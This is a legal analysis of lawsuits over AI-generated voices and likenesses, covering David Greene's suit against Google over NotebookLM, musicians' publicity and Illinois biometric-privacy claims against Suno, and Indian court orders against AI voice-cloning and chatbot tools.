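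But the company tested Greene because listeners had already singled him out, and its control group was only a handful of colleagues. If one man in a thousand matched Charlie this well by chance, a population of a million men would include a thousand such matches, and the man with a national radio audience would be the one to hear about the resemblance.

The company's chief executive went further and gave a "confident opinion" that Google had trained the model on Greene's voice. The scores alone can't support that, since a model trained on Greene and a model fitted to an actor who sounds like him could produce the same score. A much better test would compare Charlie with the actor's studio recordings, which should score well above Greene's if Google's account is right. Even that result would not show whether Greene's programmes were in the general training data.

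Under *Waits*, the jury would have to decide whether people who know Greene's voice believe they are hearing him. The colleague's email and the Poynter review are more direct evidence on that question than the scores are, and a properly run listening survey would probably be better evidence than either.

### Google's attempt to make it a copyright case

On 2 March 2026 Google moved the lawsuit to federal court. Google (2026) argued in its notice of removal that all four claims concerned the unauthorised copying and distribution of recordings, and were therefore copyright claims although they were brought under state law.

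A plaintiff who pleads only state law can normally stay in state court, even when the defendant has a federal defence. Google relied on an exception called complete preemption, under which a federal statute covers a field so fully that a court treats a state claim in that field as federal from the start. Only federal courts can hear copyright claims.

Google stood to gain more than a change of court. If copyright law had governed the claims, Greene might have had very little left to sue over, because copyright doesn't prohibit imitating a voice and NPR may well own the recordings of *Morning Edition*.

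Google could point to Greene's own references to "stolen copies" and to a product "derived from his works", and to his request that the court order the deletion of data. Greene (2026), in *Plaintiff David L. Greene's Reply in Support of Motion to Remand*, answered that these passages described how Google took his voice, and that the wrong was taking it.

Judge Charles Breyer ruled for Greene on 23 July. He applied the Ninth Circuit's two-part test, and Google had to satisfy both parts:

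1. The subject matter of the state claim must fall within the subject matter of copyright, though it can do so even if no copyright protects the particular item.
2. The right that the plaintiff asserts must be equivalent to one of a copyright holder's exclusive rights, such as copying or distributing the work.

The first part is harder to apply than it looks, because almost every publicity case involves a photograph or recording that somebody owns. Two Ninth Circuit cases had different outcomes. In *Downing v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2001), a clothing company bought a photograph of surfers from the photographer and printed it in a catalogue. Copyright law did not displace the surfers' claims, because they objected to the use of their names and faces to sell clothes. In *Laws v. Sony Music* (2006), a singer objected to a sample of her song in a Jennifer Lopez track. Her claims failed because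 Sony had licensed the recording and she objected only to its reuse.

Breyer thought Greene was in the same position as the surfers. Google had focused on NotebookLM's inputs, but in the Northern District of California order he found the claims "fundamentally about the program's outputs". He concluded that each of the four rested on the alleged taking of Greene's voice or identity, and that copying was at most the means of that taking. *Laws* did not apply, because a recording can contain an entire vocal performance but not an entire voice.

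*Midler* then fitted easily, and Breyer found Greene's claims "just like those in *Midler*, but with AI rather than a voice actor."

Google says it hired a voice actor, and Greene argued that this made the suit "an open-and-shut *Midler* identity case". That overstates the similarity, because Ford's agency had told Hedwig to imitate Midler, which is different from hiring an actor who speaks in his natural voice. Greene would have to show that Google wanted the actor, or the software, to sound like him.

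Because Google failed the first part of the test, Breyer did not consider the second. He also left Google's motion to dismiss undecided, since he had no jurisdiction over the case. *BSF Team Secures Early Victory for David Greene in AI Voice Lawsuit*, by Greene's lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner, fairly calls the order an early victory, but Google can probably still raise copyright preemption as an ordinary defence in state court.

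Breyer also wrote in a footnote to the order that if Greene meant to treat the copying itself as unfair competition, copyright law would displace that part of the claim. Greene can use the training on his broadcasts as evidence of how Charlie came to sound like him, but under this reasoning he can't get damages for the training itself.

Breyer's distinction could matter to other plaintiffs. Google and Meta have asked federal judges to dismiss suits by book narrators and others who allege that the companies used their voices to develop AI systems, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). The distinction would help a narrator much less than it helped Greene if the narrator can point to training but not to a recognisable voice in the product.

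### The demurrer in state court

*Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reported on 29 October that a California judge had overruled Google's demurrer, another attempt to end the case in state court. The ruling alone does not show whether the judge thought Greene had to prove intent. Greene had alleged that Google "deliberately made" Charlie sound like him, and the judge had to assume that it did, so the claims could survive even if an accidental resemblance would not be enough.

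Google can no longer end the case at the outset by saying that it hired the actor. It would have to prove its account with evidence. Useful documents would include the casting brief, the studio directions and any messages in which staff mentioned Greene or public radio. Greene had already argued in federal court that early discovery would help settle whether Google designed NotebookLM to sound like him.

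### Liability for a resemblance nobody intended

Could Google still be liable if the documents show that it auditioned actors, chose one it liked, recorded him in his natural voice and never thought of Greene?

If Google never considered Greene's voice, it is probably not liable under section 3344 for the period before someone told it about the resemblance, because the statute requires a knowing use. Greene tries to prove knowledge from his reputation. He alleges that a company of Google's size is "undoubtedly familiar" with his rights and that the resemblance "cannot be coincidental". His fame makes it more likely that somebody at Google knew his voice, but the resemblance could still be a coincidence, and among millions of listeners some are likely to notice one.

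Besides knowledge, Greene faces the difficulty that *Midler* left imitations outside the statute. If Charlie's sound comes from the actor, the voice Google used is arguably the actor's, and telling Google about the resemblance wouldn't change that. Greene has a much better argument that the voice is his own if Google built the sound from his recordings. What went into the model may well decide the statutory claim, although Breyer could put that question aside when he decided where the case belonged.

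None of the common law claim's four elements concerns the defendant's state of mind, but intent may still be necessary when the claim rests on a sound-alike voice. *Midler*, the decision closest to Greene's facts, was limited to deliberate imitation. Greene quotes the Ninth Circuit's statement in *White v. Samsung* (1992) that "It is not important *how* defendant has appropriated plaintiff's identity, but *whether*" it has. That statement is about methods of appropriation, and nobody supposed that Samsung had acted by accident when it ran an advertisement with a robot dressed to evoke the game-show host Vanna White.

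Liability without intent has some merit. Greene's loss is the same whether or not Google meant to imitate him. Listeners think he has endorsed a product or sold his voice, and other companies may be less willing to license it. Google also chose the voice, profits from it and could change it.

The strongest argument against basing liability on resemblance alone is that a famous broadcaster could keep an unknown actor with a similar natural voice out of work. Judge Oetken had this concern about Lehrman and Sage's trademark claim. A default voice that reaches millions of people will also remind some of them of somebody, and a developer can't get consent from everyone a listener might name. A court would therefore probably be right to require more than resemblance before it awards damages.

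The evidence of intent was different for "Sky", one of the voices OpenAI offered in ChatGPT. In May 2024 many listeners thought Sky sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI companion in the film *Her*. Johansson said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked her to voice ChatGPT in September 2023, that she had declined, and that he had contacted her agent again two days before the company demonstrated its new model. On the day of the demonstration, Altman posted the word "her". OpenAI said that it had cast another actress before approaching Johansson and had never intended a resemblance, but it withdrew the voice within days, before any court was involved.

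Like Google, OpenAI said in its defence that the voice belonged to a different, paid performer. But Johansson, like Midler, could show that she had been asked and had refused. She could also point to a public remark that seemed to invite the comparison. Greene alleges nothing similar. He says Google never approached him, so he has to prove intent from the sound of the voice and any evidence he obtains in discovery.

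Intent can also change over time. OpenAI stopped using Sky soon after the complaints, whereas Charlie was still the default when Greene sued, more than a year after the Poynter review. By the day it received his complaint, at the latest, Google knew that he and others heard his voice in its product. Keeping the voice after that is deliberate, but it isn't clearly deliberate *imitation* if the actor is speaking as he always does. The German rule, which requires fault for damages but not for an order to stop, would suit an accidental resemblance well, but neither *Midler* nor section 3344 clearly provides for it. Automated similarity screening before release would give a developer this knowledge earlier, because one that had seen Greene's name at the top of a list of matches could not claim that it had never thought of him.

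## Isbell v. Suno: artists' names as prompts and voiceprints in training

Suno, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, sells an AI tool that composes and performs a whole song from a written prompt. Lovo and Google each chose the voices in their products, whereas Suno's users type in musicians' names. On 31 August 2026, the songwriter Jason Isbell, David Lowery of the bands Camper Van Beethoven and Cracker, the blues musician Guy Forsyth and the saxophonist Eduardo Calle sued Suno in federal court in Massachusetts on behalf of a proposed class of musicians. They say the company is still responsible. No judge has yet considered whether their claims are sound.

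### What a name does

In their *Class Action Complaint* (2026), Isbell and the other plaintiffs allege that Suno trained its model to connect musicians' names with the traits that identify them, and that it profits when a customer types a name, which they call a "retrieval key". As evidence, they describe demonstrations in which someone typed only a name and Suno returned songs, each with a short description and a picture. "Guy Forsyth" produced a blues-rock song titled "Guy Forsyth". "Ed Calle" produced Latin jazz and a picture of a saxophone in the shadow of palm trees (Calle lives in Florida). "Lonnie Rashid Lynn", the legal name of the rapper Common, produced a track with soul samples and the words "Three names, one man". The musicians argue that because the prompt contained only a name, any resemblance to the artist must come from Suno's choices.

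They concede that Suno's exact methods aren't public, so they describe how systems of this type generally work:

1. The developer gathers recordings from the internet, along with the text attached to them, such as the performer's name.
2. A program called a neural codec compresses the sound. A digital recording measures the sound wave up to 48,000 times a second, and the codec gets by with about 150 descriptions a second, called tokens. Each token places a moment of sound on a nested grid. The musicians compare this to locating a grain of salt on a chessboard by naming its square, dividing that square into 64 smaller ones, naming one of those, and so on. Four rounds distinguish 64⁴ positions, or nearly 17 million.
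3. A second model, of the kind behind chatbots, learns which tokens tend to follow which, and which words go with them. If the words include "Jason Isbell", the model can learn what his recordings have in common.
4. When a user types the name, the model predicts suitable tokens one at a time, and the codec turns them back into sound.

Suno disputes the third step. The musicians quote a Suno spokesperson as saying that the company intentionally does not use artist names "as a category of training metadata".

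The demonstrations don't settle this, because a language model trained only on text could turn Forsyth's name into "swampy blues-rock" and pass those words to a music model that had never been trained on the name. The prompt "MC Hammer" produced a song called "Hammer Time", but any system with some knowledge of pop music could have come up with that title without training on recordings. A convincing copy of a singer's voice would be much harder to explain that way, because words describe a timbre only roughly. The musicians allege something close to that for the bluesman Buddy Guy, whose name produced vocals that they say evoke his timbre, register and phrasing. Suno's records of the text that reached the music model would be better evidence than any of the songs.

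The suit includes no copyright claim. Many musicians have sold the rights to their recordings, but Isbell and the other plaintiffs say performers keep the rights to their identities unless they license them separately. In the copyright suits over its training, Suno argues that training is fair use. Complete Music Update (2026) pointed out that Suno needs a very different response to this suit.

The musicians allege two separate violations of the publicity laws of 14 states and Puerto Rico. The first is running a service in which artists' names work as prompts. The second is extracting artists' identifying traits during training, which would have happened before the service had any users.

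### Whose act is the prompt?

Suno asked the court on 3 November to dismiss the case. Its lawyers compared a prompt to a producer saying "let's go for something here with more of a Jason Isbell vibe", according to Klein's *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment* (2026).

The comparison helps Suno because it makes the user the producer, who decides whose sound to ask for, and Suno the band. Nobody would expect a session guitarist to pay Isbell for having listened to his records. Lovo put "Kyle Snow" on a menu and advertised him, but Suno's customers think of the name themselves and decide whether to publish the song. If only the user is using Isbell's identity, the musicians would have to show that Suno knew of a particular wrong and substantially assisted it. The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Cox*, if judges apply it here, would protect a general-purpose tool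 even more.

The musicians answer that they are suing over Suno's own conduct, which was complete before any user typed a prompt. Suno built the system, decided which names would work and sells access to it. They add that Suno pays commissions to marketing partners, some of whom have published tutorials on making songs that sound like a named act. That allegation could matter a great deal, because even the maker of a general tool can be liable for encouraging its misuse. But paying a partner commission isn't the same as approving the partner's tutorial. The musicians show that Suno reviews posts in a different promotional programme, but they would need evidence that it knew about these tutorials.

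Suno is also in a position like that of Ula Hedwig, the singer who imitated Bette Midler, and no court has decided what Hedwig would have owed Midler. The musicians' best evidence that Suno itself used their names may be the song titles and lyrics. When Suno's system titles a song "Guy Forsyth" or has a synthetic voice sing a musician's name, it is harder to argue that only the user has used the name.

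### A name turned into a list of genres

Suno also says users can't prompt its model with artists' names directly. Klein reported that the service first translates a name into genre tags, so "Duran Duran" becomes "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock". If this works reliably, it is a powerful defence, because those three tags would fit dozens of bands and the resulting song would not be based on Duran Duran in particular.

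The musicians say the filter is ineffective and lets many names through. They also argue that the translation proves their case, because Suno must recognise an artist before it can offer substitutes. They say Suno used to refuse prompts that named artists.

Suno's first answer is much better than its second. Any filter has to recognise a name to remove it, and a rule that treated recognition as misuse would discourage developers from filtering. But a song with the artist's name in its lyrics can't have come from three genre tags. How often that happens is a question of fact, which Suno can't win on a motion to dismiss if the musicians have plausibly alleged that the filter fails.

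### Style and identity

Anyone may play in the style of Jason Isbell. Suno argues that Congress chose not to give artists property in a style, and that publicity suits like this one would create "a shadow state law IP regime". Musicians learn by imitation. Isbell grew up near the studios of Muscle Shoals, Alabama, and his complaint says the session players there mentored and shaped him. State publicity law applies to people as well as to software, so a right that covered the sound of Isbell's records could also be a problem for young songwriters who admire him.

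The musicians claim "no ownership of country music, of Americana music, or of any genre", and they do not object to a machine that makes blues. They also accept some uses of an artist's name, such as a streaming service listing Isbell so that listeners can find his records. They object to Suno because, they say, using his name as a prompt there produces a substitute for him.

This distinction is easy to apply to genre, because a customer who asks for "Americana with slide guitar" has not used anyone's identity. It is much harder to apply to Calle, who plays the saxophone. The musicians argue that a player's tone, phrasing and attack identify him the way a voice identifies a singer. That may be true for a listener who knows Calle's 1,700 albums, but those qualities are also what most musicians mean by style.

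Most of the demonstrations would fail the test in *Waits*, which requires listeners to believe that they are hearing the artist. The musicians write that the songs evoke an artist even when the songs fall short of the artist's talent, and they rely on *White v. Samsung*, in which nobody mistook the robot for Vanna White. But Samsung put its robot in an advertisement whose joke depended on her. Prompting with the name of the band Less Than Jake produced a ska-punk song about a parking lot, and that song doesn't depend on the band in the same way.

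The musicians also argue that an artist's obscurity is no defence, because Suno's use of a name shows that the identity is valuable to it. This doesn't follow, because a system trained on nearly all the music on the internet will respond to many names that nobody at the company ever considered.

The musicians' strongest claim is probably over the use of their names, because a name isn't a style. They may have more trouble getting the order they want, because they have asked the court to stop Suno from exploiting their voices, names, and "identifying attributes and simulations thereof". A ban on using the names would be clear, but nobody could obey a ban on simulating a saxophonist's attributes without knowing which parts of his playing identify him and which are only style.

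Suno also argues that copyright law preempts the claims. Judge Breyer's distinction in *Greene* between what a program produces and what went into it would help the musicians more with their claims about name prompts than with those about voiceprint extraction.

### The First Amendment

The First Amendment protects speech from government restriction, and a court judgment in a private lawsuit can count as a restriction. Suno contends that this protection covers naming an artist to describe a sound. Critics, record shops and musicians looking for a drummer do this routinely, and it is often the shortest way to describe the sound they mean. The songs are also expression, even when a customer makes one in thirty seconds.

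Illinois's publicity statute codifies part of this protection by exempting the use of a person's identity in a musical work, unless the work is itself an advertisement. In a related suit, Google (2026) argued that courts read the exemption broadly to avoid free speech problems.

The musicians reply that Suno uses Isbell's name as a functional part of a product it sells by subscription, not to discuss him, and that the First Amendment doesn't protect this commercial use. They write that ordinary advertising pushes a celebrity's identity at the public, while Suno lets customers "pull" it on demand.

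Selling something for profit doesn't remove its protection; newspapers and films are sold for profit and are still protected. But under Illinois law, as Google points out, the identity must "help sell something", and in *D'Ambrosio v. Meta* (2026) the federal appeals court in Chicago wrote that a "free-floating profit motive is not enough". So the musicians need evidence that people subscribe because using artists' names in prompts works. The tutorials are some evidence of that. Suno's statements that it trained on essentially all the good music on the open internet are weaker evidence, because they don't advertise any particular musician's work.

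California courts apply a different test, which the state's supreme court set out in *Comedy III v. Saderup* (2001). It distinguishes works that use a celebrity's likeness as raw material for something new from works that are essentially imitations of the celebrity. An artist who sold T-shirts with his drawing of the Three Stooges lost under this test. A Suno song with its own tune and words would often pass, but a vocal that listeners mistook for a real singer's might not.

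One demonstration from the musicians' side seems designed to get around all these difficulties. Someone generated a song by using the name of The Chicks, a country trio, as a prompt, saved the vocals with a feature for paying customers, and used those vocals to sing "Have you driven a Ford lately". If listeners took the voices for The Chicks and a car dealer broadcast the result, the free speech defence would look weak and the facts would be very close to *Midler*, though the dealer, not Suno, would be in Ford's position.

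### The new complaint and the order of 25 November

On 24 November the musicians filed an amended complaint that added 16 plaintiffs, for a total of 20. *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) lists The Chicks, Carl Craig, Franz Nicolay and the estates of the salsa bandleader Willie Colón and the soul singer Sam Moore among the new plaintiffs. Suno had argued that the first four plaintiffs could not sue under the laws of states where they didn't live, or on behalf of dead artists. The new plaintiffs include living musicians from ten more states and the heirs of two dead artists.

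The next day Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion to dismiss in light of the new filing, according to Houghton. An amended complaint replaces the old one, so Suno's motion addressed a complaint that was no longer in effect. Houghton credits her with "keeping the case alive", but Kelley decided nothing about names, style or free speech, and Suno can make the same arguments against the new version.

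The amended complaint also covers v6, the model Suno released in September. Suno says it built v6 from scratch using only licensed music from partners such as Warner Music Group, BMG and Believe. The musicians respond that a label's licence for recordings doesn't include the performer's identity. When Warner announced its deal with Suno, it promised artists an "opt-in" for the use of their names, likenesses and voices in new AI songs, which supports the musicians' argument. The musicians also allege that v6 still accepts artists' names as prompts. They say "Franz Nicolay" produced folk-punk led by an accordion, and "Willie Colón" produced salsa with trombones and lyrics containing his name, spelled with the accent. Suno says its current models convert artists' names into general descriptions of music.

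The v6 allegations could weaken half of the case. If Suno is telling the truth about the training and Nicolay's records were not in the licensed catalogues, his name worked as a prompt without his recordings, presumably because some part of the system was trained on text about him. The claim over name prompts would survive, but the claim that Suno extracted his traits from his music would be hard to sustain, at least for that model. If his records were in the catalogues, the dispute would be over what a label can license on a performer's behalf.

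### The Illinois biometric law

One of the musicians' claims, under Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), does not require imitation. According to Common Dreams, the act regulates what companies do with fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the retina, iris, hand or face. Before collecting any of these, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must publish a policy on when it will delete the data, and protect the data as well as it protects its other sensitive information. It may not sell or otherwise profit from the data, and it needs consent or a legal reason to disclose them.

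Anyone "aggrieved by a violation" can sue. The statute provides $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual damages if greater, plus legal fees. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a plaintiff needs no injury beyond the violation itself. For a hypothetical class of 10,000 Illinois singers, damages would come to $10 million for negligent violations or $50 million for intentional or reckless ones, even if none of the singers had lost work.

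Isbell and the other plaintiffs ask for the higher figure. They also allege that Suno violated the act again each time it used the voiceprints, including to train each new version of its model. That may not increase the damages much, because under a 2024 amendment, a person can recover only once when a company repeatedly collects their data by the same method.

Biometric privacy law suits people whom publicity law serves badly, because a plaintiff doesn't have to be famous or find a song or an advertisement that sounds like her. If training collects voiceprints, the violation is complete before the product exists. ABA Journal's *Musicians in this state are suing AI companies under biometric privacy law* quotes Matthew Kugler, a law professor at Northwestern University, as saying that such claims are novel and could let plaintiffs avoid the fair use defence.

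The act does not define "voiceprint". The musicians describe it as a set of computed measurements that can identify a person from any recording, and they say Suno measured features such as pitch contours, breath dynamics and formants, the resonances of a singer's throat and mouth. Google's similar definition in the related suit requires a voiceprint to record what distinguishes a voice from all others and to be usable to identify the speaker. So the parties mostly agree on the definition, but they disagree about whether training creates voiceprints.

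### Whether training features identify anyone

In May 2026 a group of Illinois journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators brought BIPA suits against nine companies, including Google, Meta, Amazon, Apple and ElevenLabs. They allege that the companies took voiceprints from recordings to build voice products without consent, notice or a deletion policy. Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI* lists NotebookLM's Audio Overviews among the Google products named by the plaintiffs. Unlike David Greene, who has to show that the host in that product sounds like him, the plaintiffs could win even if its voice resembled none of theirs.

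Google and Meta asked the courts in late July to dismiss the narrators' suits, and there is no report of a ruling on either motion. Google had already set out its defence in June in *Kogon v. Google*, a suit independent musicians brought over its music generator, Lyria. Google argues first that training isolates nobody's voice. It says that, by the plaintiffs' own account, the developer anonymised, chopped up and mixed the recordings, and no step produced a file on any one singer. Google also says the plaintiffs haven't found a single voiceprint in Magenta RealTime, a relative of Lyria that it released with all 800 million parameters.

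Google then argues that even measurements of one person's voice would fall outside the act unless they could identify her. It relies on *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), which concerned "face signatures", strings of numbers that Meta computed from photographs, each representing one image of a face. The Ninth Circuit held that the act did not cover them because nobody could identify the plaintiff from one.

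This defence is strong against the Suno complaint's claim that the codec's tokens are voiceprints. The voiceprints in Greene's case came from models built to compare speakers. A good voiceprint stays much the same when a person says different words, and changes when someone else speaks. A codec's tokens are meant to rebuild a particular recording, including the microphone buzz and the guitar. A compact disc also contains everything a listener needs to recognise a singer, but people don't call it a voiceprint.

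The musicians have a better argument about names. They say that Suno stored voice data under each artist's name, much as a bank files a sample of a customer's voice to recognise her next call. The comparison isn't exact, because the bank uses a voice to identify a person, while Suno uses a name to produce a sound. Still, a model that could reliably sing like Buddy Guy on request would have to contain information that distinguished him from other singers, and an engineer might be able to use that information to recognise him. Google argues that the act covers collecting a voiceprint, not possessing information that someone could process into one. No court has applied the act to a model like this, and the outcome may well depend on what experts find inside it.

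Both companies have also written consent notices for users who upload their voices. Suno's customers must first agree to the processing of data that "may be considered biometric information". Google tells users of a service called ProducerAI that its models "may extract a biometric voiceprint" from their vocal recordings. Isbell and the others cite Suno's notice as proof that it knew when consent was necessary. Google replies that its notice covers only what users upload. The distinction makes technical sense, because a feature that copies one customer's voice has to separate that voice from the rest, and training on millions of songs may not. But the notices show that the companies could ask for consent when they wanted to.

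Geography is another obstacle, because Illinois statutes generally apply only when the events took place primarily and substantially in Illinois. The musicians say Suno's violations meet this test because the Illinois class members live there and were harmed there. But to explain why they sued in Massachusetts, they also say that Suno directed every act in the complaint from its Cambridge headquarters and carried out a substantial part of that conduct there, which is hard to reconcile with their first claim. An earlier group of musicians sued Suno in Illinois in October 2025 (Loevy & Loevy, *Woulard v Suno Complaint*, 2025), but Suno (2026) responded that the Illinois court had no jurisdiction over it.

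### Voiceprint rulings in other cases

The closest rulings so far concern voices that companies recorded from their own users. In June 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss an Illinois woman's BIPA suit over voiceprints that Meta allegedly collected from Messenger users. Whether Meta had obtained her recordings in a way "capable of identifying her" was still in dispute, according to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*. Google wants the musicians' suit dismissed on the same issue, and the ruling suggests that resolving it can require evidence.

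In September Meta won a similar case. A California man had sued over his Messenger voice data under an anti-hacking law, and the judge found that he had authorised its use (Kimery, 2026, *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*). The decision doesn't interpret the Illinois act, but Google makes a related argument in *Kogon*, that the musicians gave it a broad licence when they uploaded their songs to YouTube. Even if YouTube's terms do allow training, a general licence to use uploaded content falls short of the specific written release that BIPA requires. The argument also doesn't apply to musicians who never uploaded anything.

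The BIPA voice case that has advanced furthest is about Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Levine (2025) reports in *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* that a federal judge has certified a class of Illinois residents for whom Amazon created a "Voice ID", and that the parties scheduled mediation for 29 October. A Voice ID is meant to recognise who is speaking, so Amazon would have difficulty arguing that it doesn't identify anyone.

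## Jubin Nautiyal and Sonakshi Sinha: Indian orders against AI tools

A Bombay judge said in July 2024 that a company wrongs a singer merely by supplying a tool that can imitate him, a question no American court has decided. Indian courts have since barred the makers of voice and chatbot tools from imitating a series of celebrities. The singer Jubin Nautiyal and the actress Sonakshi Sinha each obtained such an order from the Delhi High Court in early 2026. Both orders are interim, and the judges issued them before any AI company had answered the claims.

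### From the person who uses a tool to the company that makes it

Anil Kapoor's 2023 suit, which later judges often cite, was mainly about people who exploited his fame. SFLC.in's *Anil Kapoor v. Simply Life India* lists merchandise, domain-name squatting, false claims about him as a motivational speaker and pictures morphed with AI tools. The Quint reported that Justice Prathiba Singh's interim order barred people from using AI to make money from his image. She wrote that freely available tools let any "illegal and unauthorised user" imitate a celebrity. In that passage she treated the user as the wrongdoer and did not discuss the tools' makers.

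Arijit Singh, one of the best-known singers of Hindi film songs, also sued makers of AI tools. His suit listed 38 defendants, the last a placeholder for people he could not identify. They included Amazon, Google, sellers of Arijit Singh pillows and face masks, and a pub in Bengaluru that had allegedly used his picture to advertise an event. Eight were AI platforms or people who ran or promoted them.

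According to Singh, Jammable customers could submit a YouTube link or an audio file and get the audio back in his voice. The site displayed the voice model with his name and photograph. He also described a page where the company behind TopMediai explained how to turn text into his voice. A third site allegedly held a dataset of 456 of his songs. This was apparently Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, since Inc42's *Bombay HC Restrains AI Platforms From Unauthorised Cloning Of Arijit Singh’s Voice* lists it among the defendants. If so, a user may have chosen Singh and uploaded the songs.

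In the Bombay High Court's *Arijit Singh v. Codible Ventures LLP* (2024), Justice R.I. Chagla ruled ex parte that a claimant must be a celebrity, must be identifiable from the defendant's use, and must show that the use was for commercial gain. He thought Singh had met all three conditions prima facie. He also wrote that offering an AI tool that converts any voice into a celebrity's without permission itself violates the celebrity's rights.

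Chagla was more cautious about restricting speech. Some defendants had posted tutorials on cloning Singh's voice, and he ordered them to remove the references to Singh but let the rest of the videos stay up. He accepted that free expression covers critique and commentary, but not commercial exploitation of a persona. The order initially ran for less than six weeks, until 3 September 2024, and any defendant could ask him to change it.

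Fourteen months later, Justice Arif Doctor of the Bombay High Court relied on Chagla's reasoning in *Asha Bhosle v. Mayk Inc* (2025). Bhosle, a singer, had sued Mayk Inc over a website that offered a clone of her voice. She also complained of YouTube videos in which the clone performed songs she had never sung. Justice Doctor repeated Chagla's sentence about tools almost word for word, but called it his "prima facie view", meaning a first impression that he could revise after hearing the other side.

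Mayk had received the court papers but did not appear, and Doctor took its absence as support for Bhosle's case. That absence is weak evidence, since a foreign company may stay away because it has no assets in India or fears that appearing would look like accepting the court's authority.

### Nautiyal's order against voice models

Nautiyal sings for Hindi films and has about 12 million followers on Instagram. On 19 February 2026, in the Delhi High Court's *Jubin Nautiyal v. Jammable Limited* (2026), Justice Tushar Rao Gedela considered claims against four kinds of defendant:

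- Jammable and three others, some of them AI platforms, which had allegedly used machine learning to reproduce his name, voice and manner of singing for profit.
- Other websites and sellers, including the design marketplace Creative Fabrica, which allegedly sold goods with his name or likeness.
- Services such as Amazon and Flipkart, which carried other people's listings or posts.
- Unknown people, and two government departments that could help to enforce an order.

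Gedela's finding is one paragraph long. He thought that Nautiyal had a strong prima facie case and was well known, and that money might not repair the damage to his image. He did not discuss how the tools worked, who had chosen to clone Nautiyal, or whether the results sounded like him.

The prohibitions are much more detailed than the finding. The order bars Jammable, nine other numbered defendants and the unknown people from exploiting Nautiyal's persona for commercial or personal gain, including by "creating or using artificial intelligence voice models or voice conversion tool" that imitate him. It also bars them from selling goods or services that exploit his persona. Most of the wording about voice models had already appeared in Singh's order, where Chagla took it from the relief that Singh's lawyers had requested. That wording has become a standard term, but no judge has explained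 what an AI company must do to comply with it.

Gedela ordered the hosting services to take down or block the links in an annex, do the same with any further infringing links Nautiyal sent them, and tell him what they knew about the people responsible. The annex has 79 entries, none of them on an AI tool. Thirty-nine are on Amazon, mostly for posters, stickers and pen drives, and 25 are on YouTube, at least four of which look like mistyped copies of earlier entries. The list also includes five Instagram accounts that appear, from their names, to belong to Nautiyal's fans.

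### Sinha's order against chatbots

Sinha, who made her film debut in *Dabangg* in 2010, sued two AI chatbot companies, both incorporated in Delaware: Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, and the company behind JanitorAI. She also sued fourteen others, mostly sellers of jewellery, saris and other clothing who had allegedly used her picture to suggest that she endorsed them. The remaining defendants were unknown people, along with four domain name registrars and two government departments that she included only so that they could help carry out the court's orders.

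Sinha described how users make a character on Character.AI. They can write up to 500 characters on its personality and up to 4,096 on the conversation's setting. They can also upload an audio clip, and the chatbot will speak in a voice made from it. JanitorAI offered similar customisable characters. Sinha said both services hosted chatbots that posed as her and often produced obscene material.

Sinha's account was less clear about who had made these chatbots. In one passage she said the companies let users create characters, and in another that the companies "have deployed multiple chatbots" that impersonate her. The companies would have a much better defence if users, rather than their own staff, had written the descriptions and uploaded the audio.

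In *Sonakshi Sinha v. Character Technologies Inc*, Justice Jyoti Singh of the Delhi High Court made a preliminary finding on 20 March 2026 that both AI companies, the unidentified defendants and all fourteen other businesses were unlawfully exploiting Sinha's persona for commercial gain. A jeweller who puts Sinha's photograph beside a pair of earrings has chosen to use her image, while Character Technologies may have supplied only a blank form and a model to answer in character. The judge made the same finding about both and didn't resolve whether this difference affects liability.

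*Delhi HC Directs Sonakshi Sinha To Submit Defendant Wise Infringing URLs* (Ojha, 2026) reported that the judge found the material unclear at the hearing and asked for a table of links arranged by defendant. The final order includes one. Character Technologies had to remove three links and JanitorAI two, within 36 hours of receiving the order. Neither the companies nor their "subscribers" may use Sinha's name, image, voice or likeness without consent for commercial or personal gain, through AI chatbots or any other technology.

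### The August order for Khushi Kapoor

The same judge used slightly newer wording on 12 August 2026 in the Delhi High Court case *Khushi Kapoor v. Ashok Kumar/John Doe* (CS(COMM) 869/2026). The actress Khushi Kapoor had sued JanitorAI over chatbots, and SeaArt, a Hong Kong company with an AI image generator. According to Kapoor, SeaArt accepted her name as a prompt and showed a page of AI-generated pictures of her to anyone who searched for her name.

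The list of forbidden technologies now includes "Voice Cloning" and "Synthetic Media", but the judge left "voice" out of the list of protected attributes, though Sinha's order had included it. The omission probably makes no difference, because a clone of Kapoor's voice would still fall under "any other attributes of her persona".

The order gives less reasoning about toolmakers than the one in March. Kapoor's lawyer had asked only for the removal of listed links for the time being, but the judge barred SeaArt and JanitorAI from exploiting Kapoor's persona at all until the next hearing on 18 December. She made specific findings about unknown people, who had uploaded sexual images among other things, and about a company that licensed photographs, but none about SeaArt or JanitorAI.

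### Is supplying the tool a wrong in itself?

Chagla stated directly in *Singh* that a company violates the singer's rights by making the tool available, before any customer uses it. But he justified this by what customers might do, which is a reason to blame the company as a helper. He wrote that the tools "facilitate" misuse of a voice and that their makers were "emboldening" internet users to create counterfeit recordings.

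He did not have to choose between the two theories, because a judge can stop an imitation by restraining either the person who made it or the company that helped. The choice would matter if Singh asked for damages. The company might be able to rely on the safe harbour in Section 79 if it merely stored what users had made, but not if supplying the tool was its own violation, because the safe harbour covers only third parties' material.

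Even under the helper theory, a voice converter would struggle to meet Section 79's condition against modifying content, because its whole service is to modify customers' recordings. Character Technologies would have a similar problem because its model composes each reply. It could fairly argue, though, that the user picked the character.

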